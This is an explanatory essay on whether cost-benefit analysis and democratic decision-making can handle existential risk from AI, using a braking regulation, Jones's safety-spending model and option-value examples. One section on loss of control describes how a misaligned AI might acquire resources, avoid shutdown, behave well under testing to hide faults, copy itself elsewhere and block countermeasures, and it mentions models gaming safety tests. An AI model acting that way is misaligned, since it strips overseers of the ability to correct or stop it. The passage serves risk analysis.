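# Why existential risks from AI strain cost-benefit analysis and democratic decision-making

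## How technology decisions are usually made, and why AI may be an exception

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments that regulate a technology normally weigh its costs against its benefits, consult the people it affects and correct their mistakes later. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers doubt that this procedure can handle the most extreme AI risks. Others think it can, and that the problem is that governments fail to use it. A third group sees no reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. A rule about car brakes illustrates how the procedure works and what it assumes.

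### An ordinary decision

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2021 the US Congress directed the Department of Transportation to require it in all new passenger vehicles. The department's road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote the requirement and explained its reasoning in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

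NHTSA first considered the size of the problem. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians. The agency then asked whether the market would solve the problem without regulation. Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit low-speed automatic braking voluntarily, and about 90 percent of the new light vehicles that they and other manufacturers made in 2022 had some form of automatic braking. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths happen above 40 km/h. NHTSA also publishes safety ratings for car buyers, but only about 65 percent of new vehicles met the braking tests in those ratings, and ratings had brought two earlier safety technologies to only about 70 percent of vehicles. So the agency chose a binding standard, which it expected to save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries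 a year.

To compare lives with dollars, regulators use the value of a statistical life, the amount of money assigned to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This total is not the price of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation currently uses the same $14.2 million figure, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

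In this example, where every figure except the $14.2 million is invented, a country sells one million new cars a year and its regulator is considering two braking devices. The basic device costs $100 a car. Engineers think it is equally likely to prevent 35 deaths or 5 over the life of one year's cars, so the expected number is (0.5 × 35) + (0.5 × 5) = 20. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The advanced device costs $250 a car and would prevent an expected 30 deaths. Cost-benefit analysis compares the options by adding up their expected gains and losses in money.

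| Option (illustration) | Cost | Expected deaths avoided | Value at $14.2 million each | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Basic device | $100 million | 20 | $284 million | $184 million |
| Advanced device | $250 million | 30 | $426 million | $176 million |

Both devices are better than doing nothing, and the basic one is slightly better than the advanced one, which would cost another $150 million and prevent another ten deaths, worth $142 million. Public comment could reverse the result. If a supplier showed that the advanced device would cost only $220 a car at volume, its net benefit would rise to $206 million. Now suppose the regulator keeps to the basic device and the engineers' more pessimistic guess turns out to be right. After three years, crash records show that the device prevents 5 deaths for each year's cars, worth $71 million, at a cost of $100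 million. The regulator withdraws the rule. The country has lost $29 million a year, or $87 million in all, and can choose again with better information.

The real braking rule passed the cost-benefit test by a much wider margin. NHTSA put its cost at $354 million a year and its net benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The annual cost comes to just under $1 million for each of the 362 deaths avoided per year, even if preventing injuries is given no value.

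Those figures alone did not settle the matter. NHTSA published a draft in June 2023 and received over 1,000 comments. It kept most of the draft but gave most manufacturers more than five years to comply, until September 2029, instead of the four at most it had first proposed. GAO, Congress's audit office, summarized the costs and benefits for lawmakers in its *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*. The manufacturers still objected. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that they petitioned the agency, won minor changes in November 2024, and went to a federal appeals court in January 2025; the court then put the case on hold while a new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. It cited tests in which 2025-model vehicles struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety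 advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

This process has been slow. Five years after Congress acted, no manufacturer has to comply yet, and if the 2024 estimate was right, the rule would save 362 lives for each year it was in full effect. But everyone who thought the rule was mistaken had somewhere to object, and the agency could revise it using evidence from cars already on the road.

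### What the procedure takes for granted

Five conditions made this possible. Road safety meets them so reliably that regulators rarely need to state them.

1. Officials could price the losses. Crashes kill a small share of a population at a time, and people show by what they buy how much a small reduction in risk is worth to them.
2. They could estimate the probabilities, because they had decades of crash records and had been testing braking systems since 2010.
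3. They could correct mistakes, at a cost in money, time and some lives.
4. The people affected had representation. Drivers, manufacturers and pedestrians' advocates could comment, vote or sue.
5. The decision-maker would survive to learn. However badly the rule turned out, there would still be an agency to read the crash figures and a public to complain about them.

Most decisions about AI meet these conditions about as well as the braking rule does. For example, if software that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects qualified people, an auditor can measure how often, a court can put a figure on lost wages, the applicants can complain, and the employer can switch the software off. (Lost wages may not capture the whole wrong of discrimination, but that doubt arises about human recruiters too.) AI in medicine is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the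 scientific evidence, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. That rate is alarming, but a regulator can use it to demand a trial, restrict a device or recall it.

Other AI decisions meet only some of the conditions. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that the resulting risks spread irreversibly, since no developer can recall the copies. Publishing weights therefore fails the third condition, but it still meets the fifth, because if people misuse the model, governments will be around to see the damage and treat the next release differently.

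The hard case is a decision that might fail on every count. The usual example is whether to build a superintelligence when its developers do not know whether they could control it. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### How people might lose control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that shape what happens to them. Writers disagree about whether it must be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat loss of control as necessarily irreversible, and they propose a scale with three levels. Deviations,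 the lowest level, cause harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The distinction matters because the ordinary procedure still works after deviations and might still work after the bounded cases, though those would do terrible harm. Only permanent loss makes correction impossible, and even that need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts as irrecoverable a world in which people survive but no longer influence its direction. This would also be an existential catastrophe under the definition above if it reduced humanity's prospects drastically enough.

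Such an outcome is supposed to come about as follows. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions is called misaligned. While such a system is weak, people notice the fault and retrain it. A much more capable system could plan over long periods, and many goals are easier to achieve by acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown, and behaving well under test so that developers see nothing to correct. If people have meanwhile given the system access to computing infrastructure, money or critical services, it could copy itself elsewhere or block their countermeasures, and correction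 would come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must hold together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. The system need not be malicious or conscious. The report also mentions a slower, passive route, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system having seized it.

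Experts differ widely on how likely these outcomes are. Some regard extinction as plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report found that systems had shown the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary forms, mostly in laboratories, and could not yet operate autonomously for long. That assessment quickly became dated. By July, Bengio and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of more serious problems. Such behaviour makes dangerous systems harder to recognise, but a model that games a test is still far from being able to stop people switching it off.

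### Leigh's diagnosis

In his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, asked how economists should treat existential risks. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh argues that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes, risks that can be priced and outcomes that can be compared within a familiar range. Economists study recessions, floods and wars, but they can also study the recovery from each of these.

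He makes the contrast exact with a textbook formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. E is the expected value, and the integral sums over all future time. S_t is a survival term, equal to 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. In a depression, c_t falls for some years and then recovers, while S_t stays at 1. Extinction sets S_t to 0, which makes every later term in the sum zero, so no later growth can make up for it.

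The lecture also bears on the other conditions. Leigh contrasts the annual chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, with species-ending risks, for which estimates rest on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. Sometimes nobody can specify the probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. As for representation, most of the people with a stake in humanity's survival do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, which Leigh takes as a reason to put more weight on prevention when the probabilities are unclear.

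He warns economists against setting cost-benefit analysis aside, because it offers a disciplined way to account for the scale of the loss. He would rather expand it to include how any frontier technology affects the hazard rate, the chance of extinction in a given period, as well as output. He attributes much of the trouble to incentives. A firm that builds a more capable system keeps most of the profit and bears little of the risk. A country that pays for safety shares the benefit with every other country, so each has reason to let others pay. A government that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to show for it.

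One complaint is that cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody can supply the probabilities it needs. Another is that it clearly supports spending far more on safety, but governments ignore it. Leigh reconciles the two by noting that prevention can be worth paying for even if the probability of disaster is quite modest, so nobody has to settle on a single figure. This is a good reply when deciding whether to spend more on safety, since a wide range of estimates leads to the same answer. It helps less in deciding whether to build the system at all. Leigh himself cites economic models in which people would prefer never to develop transformative AI under some assumptions and would welcome it under others, so that decision depends on the disputed numbers.

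### Three views of the problem

The wider dispute is about which of the five conditions AI breaks. Those who think the framework fails argue that AI could break several at once. An analyst can cope with an unknown probability if there will be a second chance, and with an irreversible choice if the odds are well known. A superintelligence that nobody can shut down might offer neither a second chance nor well-known odds, and it would impose the risk on people who never had a say. On this view, a cost-benefit calculation would still produce a number, but the number would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

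Defenders of cost-benefit analysis accept that the loss would be permanent but argue that it can still be analyzed. The economist Charles Jones uses standard tools, including the value of a statistical life, and finds a case for very large spending on AI safety even if future generations are given no weight. If that is right, the failure is political, and a new decision rule would do little to fix it, because governments that ignore cost-benefit analysis could ignore its replacement too.

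Finally, some people regard AI as a normal technology that societies will absorb and regulate as they did earlier ones. They can accept that permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe, but they think people are unlikely to reach it without many smaller failures first, each of which would leave time for correction. They therefore disagree with the other two camps mainly about how AI will develop and how people will deploy it, and evidence could in principle shift that disagreement.

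A person can hold more than one of these views if each applies to a different decision. For example, someone can consistently support regulating hiring software the same way as brakes, think cost-benefit analysis is good enough to show that governments spend too little on AI safety, and doubt that it can determine whether to build a superintelligence.

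## Putting a price on human extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, says he at first thought the question of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk was too open-ended for standard economics. The Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind, because Americans had given up a noticeable share of their income to avoid a risk of death, and economists already had models of that choice. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds a similar model for AI.

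He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth about $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is around $85,000. If the risk arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, the amount is equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. But this is what people would pay to eliminate the risk completely, which isn't possible, so the model also accounts for how much spending reduces the risk.

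### Jones's condition

Jones imagines a single person who stands in for the whole population and lives through a dangerous period of about ten years. She has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, so c = y − x. Consumption gives her wellbeing u(c). At the end of the period AI kills her with probability δ(x), which falls as she spends more. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life. It is worth V in units of wellbeing, and she discounts it by a factor β because it comes later. She chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

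u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

Spending slightly more costs her u′(c), the wellbeing she would have got from consuming the money. It gains her −δ′(x) · βV, the fall in the risk multiplied by what survival is worth to her. She should go on spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The rest is rearrangement. Let η be the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when she spends 1 percent more. In symbols, η = −δ′(x) · x / δ(x). Multiplying both sides of the condition by x turns the right-hand side into η · δ(x) · βV. Dividing both sides by u′(c) · c then gives

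x / c = η · δ(x) · [βV / (u′(c) · c)]

The left-hand side is safety spending relative to consumption, or s / (1 − s) if s is the share of income she spends on safety. The term in square brackets is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So spending relative to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life.

Jones then tries some deliberately low numbers. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes a 1 percent risk, well below the 5 or 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in one large survey. For effectiveness he uses 0.01, which means that spending 1 percent more would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP, or about $500 billion a year in the United States.

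### From 1.8 percent to 15.8 percent

The rough case treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed, but in the full model it falls as people spend more. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent if nobody acts, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that the discount rate is about 1 percent a year, and that future generations get no weight.

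On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That is more than a year and a half of national output, and it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
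| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

(More effective spending lowers the bill from 15.8 to 12.5 percent because people can stop sooner.)

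The baseline is nearly nine times the rough case, almost entirely because of a difference in effectiveness, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum and 0.01 in Jones's back-of-the-envelope calculation. Arguments about this kind of calculation focus mostly on the value of life and the size of the risk. Economists have studied the value of life for decades, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a year's GDP would remove.

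To account for uncertainty, Jones solves the model ten million times with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The recommended spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs the best policy is to spend at least 1 percent. In his conclusion, Jones attributes "more than 8%" to the baseline assumptions rather than to this average, but his tables give 15.8 percent for the baseline.

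The average depends on the ranges he draws from. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP. Few simulations represent the view that the risk is 1 in 10,000, since only one run in 200 has a risk that low.

### When the model recommends spending nothing

In a third of the runs the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth the lost consumption. Jones shows that the condition is approximately

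ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would be willing to pay to get rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth $10 million now and $7.5 million in ten years' time, when a quarter of it has passed. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying by the 1 percent risk and by the half that money can remove gives a WTP of 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above 1.

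If spending is five times less effective, the figure falls to 0.6 and the model's optimal spending is zero. Optimal spending is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. So a person who thinks AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone in the next decade, and who accepts the rest of Jones's baseline, should spend nothing. That conclusion seems too strong, because it depends on the assumption that the first dollar is only moderately effective. If a few cheap precautions would do far more good per dollar than the average, they could be worth taking at much lower levels of risk.

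Jones uses a comparison with Covid-19 to make the large numbers seem less strange. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. If that was a sensible response, a 1 percent risk of extinction should justify a similar loss. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks 4 percent was the optimal amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

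AI risk also differs from Covid in that people who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves, while someone who pays a tax for AI safety research lowers everyone's risk, including her own, by an amount too small to notice. Behavior during Covid is good evidence that people will give up a lot of income to avoid death, but weaker evidence that they will do it collectively for a danger they cannot see.

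### A package that voters might accept

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that the United States spend much less, up to $400 billion over ten years, on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and claim the spending would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

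There are fewer than 9 billion people in the world, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion would give an American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

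Most of these assumptions are unfavourable to the package. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a life worth $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But the benefits are proportional to the claimed reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world, each consistent with what we know, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. If it would do so in only one of two thousand, the package fails the cost-benefit test under the unfavourable assumptions.

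The package is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. This helps Shulman and Thornley's case on AI, because such a small sum is easier to justify. On the same harsh assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, it would pay for itself if it had about a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. The whole package would be harder for a smaller country to justify, since one with a fifth of the US population would get about a fifth of the benefit. They suggest that countries could split the bill.

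Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent enormous numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley's larger argument is that this reasoning would justify policies that would get a government voted out. Such a government might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund it all. Cost-benefit analysis instead starts from what citizens are willing to pay, and US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

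They add that longtermists would lose little by settling for it, because the best precautions already pass the test and later ones partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it destroys civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk on their own, as would a monitoring system that halves the second. Once either is in place, adding the other removes only 0.25 points.

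This is a reasonable case for a $400 billion package, but it is less convincing as a claim about cost-benefit analysis in general. Jones also counts only people alive today and uses the standard value of life, yet arrives at spending about a sixth of GDP every year for a decade. Voters might also vote out a government that tried that. Whether the method produces an amount voters would accept depends on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending, so leaving out future generations does not guarantee a modest answer.

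### Multiplying up to everyone

Much of the research behind the value of a statistical life looks at workers who accept slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly more pay. A typical policy changes a person's risk of dying in the current year by about 1 in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. Jones's 1 percent is a hundred times larger, so it is unclear whether the same value of a statistical life applies.

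Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that the value of a statistical life is a local measure, valid for small changes in risk, and does not measure what people would pay to avoid certain death. Adding it up across a country may not give a sensible total either. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, or nearly 120 years of US output at the current rate. Nobody could pay that much, so the total cannot represent willingness to pay.

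In a study that Martin and Pindyck cite, Hugonnier and colleagues used data on Americans' health spending to estimate the value of a statistical life at about $8.4 million. They also estimated that a person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, as if at gunpoint. The second figure is so much lower because someone at gunpoint can hand over no more than she has. If the gunman instead asked how much money she would accept to be shot, she might say that no amount was enough, since she could not spend it. The amount people would pay to avoid a risk and the amount they would accept to bear it should be close when the risk is tiny, but they are far apart when death is certain.

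This is a serious objection to multiplying $10 million by a large risk, but Jones does that only in his opening illustration. In his model, he uses the $10 million to set the value of survival relative to a small amount of consumption, and each further dollar of spending hurts more than the last. A shortcut in his paper ignores both this and the falling effectiveness of spending, and gives a baseline figure of 40 percent of GDP. The full solution gives 15.8 percent. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a paper on Covid-19 policy, addresses the same difficulty by adjusting the value of a statistical life for risks that approach 1 percent in a single year. The size of each person's risk therefore calls for a correction, and economists know roughly how to make it.

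The fact that everyone would die together is harder to account for. A disease certain to kill 3.3 million Americans, chosen at random, and a machine with a 1 percent chance of killing all 330 million both give each person a 1 percent risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is 3.3 million in both cases. A calculation based on the value of a statistical life will therefore price them identically. But the disease would leave 99 percent of the population alive, and the country's schools and language would survive. Anyone who thinks the machine is worse must be counting something other than the sum of individual risks.

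The value of a statistical life also leaves out catastrophes without deaths. If people permanently lost control of AI but survived, an analyst using the standard figure would value the loss at zero. To price it, the analyst would have to find out what people would pay to keep governing themselves, which labour markets don't reveal.

### Nobody left to compensate

Economists often justify adding up gains and losses across people by pointing out that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. After a factory explosion, the owner can pay the victims' families and insurers can pay for the building. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

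Martin and Pindyck's model of deadly catastrophes relies on survivors in this way. When a person dies, her wealth passes to her children or to others, so it still does some good. With moderate aversion to risk and a life valued at seven times lifetime consumption, each death is as bad as an 88 percent cut in one living person's consumption. This is workable for a pandemic such as the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States and hardly changed the survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck do not apply the formula to extinction. If they did, the death of everybody would be exactly as bad as everybody living on an eighth of what they consume now. That result is strange, because a society that poor could grow rich again, while extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or to inherit the wealth of the dead.

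Although extinction would leave no survivors, Jones can still price it by doing all the accounting while everyone is alive. People can pay now to reduce a risk, and they can accept payment now for bearing one, as workers in dangerous trades do.

A company that expects to pay damages for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator is watching. No court will ever award damages for extinction, so the company would have to face the cost beforehand, through a tax or an obligation to spend money on safety. At the end of his paper, Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and fund safety research with the revenue. If such a tax were too low and extinction followed, no one could correct it.

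### Several catastrophes at once

Jones considers AI by itself, but Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) had already argued in *Averting Catastrophes* that large catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time. In their simple example, two disasters are certain to strike at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption both today and at that date.

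If there were only one disaster, people would give up 33 percent to prevent it. When the other is also coming, they would give up 40 percent, because a poorer society values each remaining dollar more. That is more than the 35 percent that prevention costs. The same is true of the other disaster, so an analyst who looked at each one separately would recommend preventing both.

Preventing both disasters would be a mistake. In Martin and Pindyck's units, welfare is −5 if society prevents neither disaster, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. Paying to prevent one leaves people so much poorer that they would give up only another 33 percent to prevent the second, which costs 35 percent. Ordinary projects do not interact like this because they are too small to affect what a country can afford.

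Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. AI is not among the seven. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should prevent five of them and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If it is more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

How much this matters for AI depends on the amount spent. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year, which is small enough for the usual method, but Jones's 15.8 percent is too large. A government that spent that much on AI risk would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics. The direction of the effect also depends on the type of disaster. Disasters that leave people poorer make it more valuable to prevent the next one, but another threat that might kill everyone makes surviving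 AI less valuable, since people could expect less time to enjoy it. Jones notes that his model could include other threats of this kind through the discount factor, and he expects them to make little difference if they are small.

### Discounting

Governments discount the future (the ρ in Leigh's formula) because money invested now would grow and because people prefer good things sooner. Over the roughly ten years considered by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, the choice of rate matters but is not decisive. The $1.27 trillion benefit shrinks to $646 billion at 7 percent and to about $945 billion at 3 percent, and both figures are more than the package costs.

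Over centuries, the value placed on future lives depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At 3 percent, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 2.6 million lives in 500 years. At zero, a life saved then counts as much as one saved today. Some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue that a positive rate of pure time preference is unethical, because being born later does not make a person matter less. They can still discount future consumption if future people will be richer, and allow for the chance that there will be no future people. Martin and Pindyck regard the rate of time preference and the degree of risk aversion as choices for policymakers, with no single correct value. In their example, preventing all seven catastrophes is worthwhile only if time preference and risk aversion are both low.

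### People who have not been born

An analyst who has settled on a discount rate still has to decide whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for people who exist, so preventing future births harms no one. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it would kill more than 8 billion people. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing summed over everyone who ever lives, so every happy life that extinction prevents is a further loss, and there could be very many.

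The value of a statistical life cannot settle the price of human extinction. Markets do not register the preferences of children or the unborn, as *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out, so the weight given to those preferences has to come from another source. Data on behaviour also cannot show which constant to add to everyone's wellbeing in Martin and Pindyck's equations, because the constant does not change any of the choices that people make. But a large enough constant turns an additional person from a loss into a gain.

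In Jones's model, optimal spending depends heavily on the weight given to future people. Counting one future generation the size of the present population, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones goes no further than one generation, but the same equation gives about 49 percent for ten such generations and about 83 percent for a thousand, with no further discounting. These results illustrate Shulman and Thornley's worry about longtermism.

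One proposed compromise is to include in cost-benefit analysis what people would pay for humanity's long-term survival, since many care about what happens after their own deaths. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed rules on access for disabled people. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's survival, that would fund $1.65 billion of refuges and similar projects annually.

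But the amount depends on how the question is asked. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The compromise also gives future people only as much weight as present people choose to give them, whereas on the total view future lives count regardless of what present people would pay to protect them.

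### Spending on safety and deciding to build

Despite all this, the price is useful for deciding whether to spend more on safety. Jones's baseline gives the unborn no weight, and giving them any would raise the recommended spending. Halving the value of life still leaves it at 8.3 percent of GDP. To defend spending next to nothing, someone would do better to argue about facts than about what a life is worth, by showing that the risk is very small or that money would hardly reduce it. Those positions are respectable, and a third of Jones's simulations support them.

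The disputed values no longer support the same conclusion when the decision is whether to build a superintelligence. Jones assumes in this model that AI will be developed, and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth, and found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary mortality. For a 60-year-old with a bad heart who gives no weight to people not yet born, a technology that might cure her could justify a substantial chance of disaster. A person who holds the total view would see a few extra decades of life for people now alive as a small gain compared with all the generations that might follow.

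Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build an AI system because they give future generations different weight. Cost-benefit analysis can work out what follows from either view, and the different answers don't mean that the method fails, but it cannot establish which view is right. An official who gives future generations zero weight because that is the usual practice has already made much of the decision, perhaps without noticing.

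## Deciding whether and when to take an irreversible risk

A government that cannot decide whether to build a superintelligence can postpone the decision. Waiting deprives people of any benefits the system would have brought, but the government may also learn whether the system is safe. The value of learning this depends largely on whether people could undo a mistake.

### Learning from mistakes

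Governments mostly learn about technologies by trial and error, as with the braking rule. That works only if people can recover from their errors and do better next time, which a permanent loss of control would prevent.

Some errors are survivable but still hard to correct. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, secondary schools might be unable to give up large language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning (Acemoglu and Lensman, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024).

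Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can still change easily once they know more. A system that might resist being switched off does very badly by that standard, so anyone who wants to build one needs to learn as much as possible beforehand.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by postponing an irreversible choice until they know more. In an example with invented numbers, a government can launch a powerful AI system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Success is worth 100, catastrophe −300, and never building the system 0. If the government waits, success is worth only 90, because the benefits come later.

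| Choice (illustration) | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 90 | −300 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 90 | 0 | 72 |

With an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 300, launching now has an expected value of 20, which is better than never building. But waiting has an expected value of 72 if it reveals for certain whether launching would be dangerous, because the delay reduces the expected gain by 8 and avoids an expected loss of 60.

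No real test is that good. If the test never rejects a safe system but catches only a fraction d of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 12 + 60d, which is more than 20 when d is above about 13 percent. So the government should wait for the test even if it misses six out of seven dangerous systems. False alarms make a test less useful, but one that catches half of the dangerous systems is still worth waiting for if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 31 percent of the safe ones.

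Waiting can also make a project worthwhile when launching it immediately would not be. If the chance of catastrophe were 30 percent, launching now would be worth −20, while waiting for a perfect test would be worth 63. An official who compared only "now" with "never" would abandon the system.

These results depend on the catastrophe being permanent. If people could shut a faulty system down after it had caused a loss of 30, launching immediately would be worth (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 30) = 74, slightly more than the 72 from waiting for a perfect test. It would be better to launch and see what happened, which is how governments treat most technologies.

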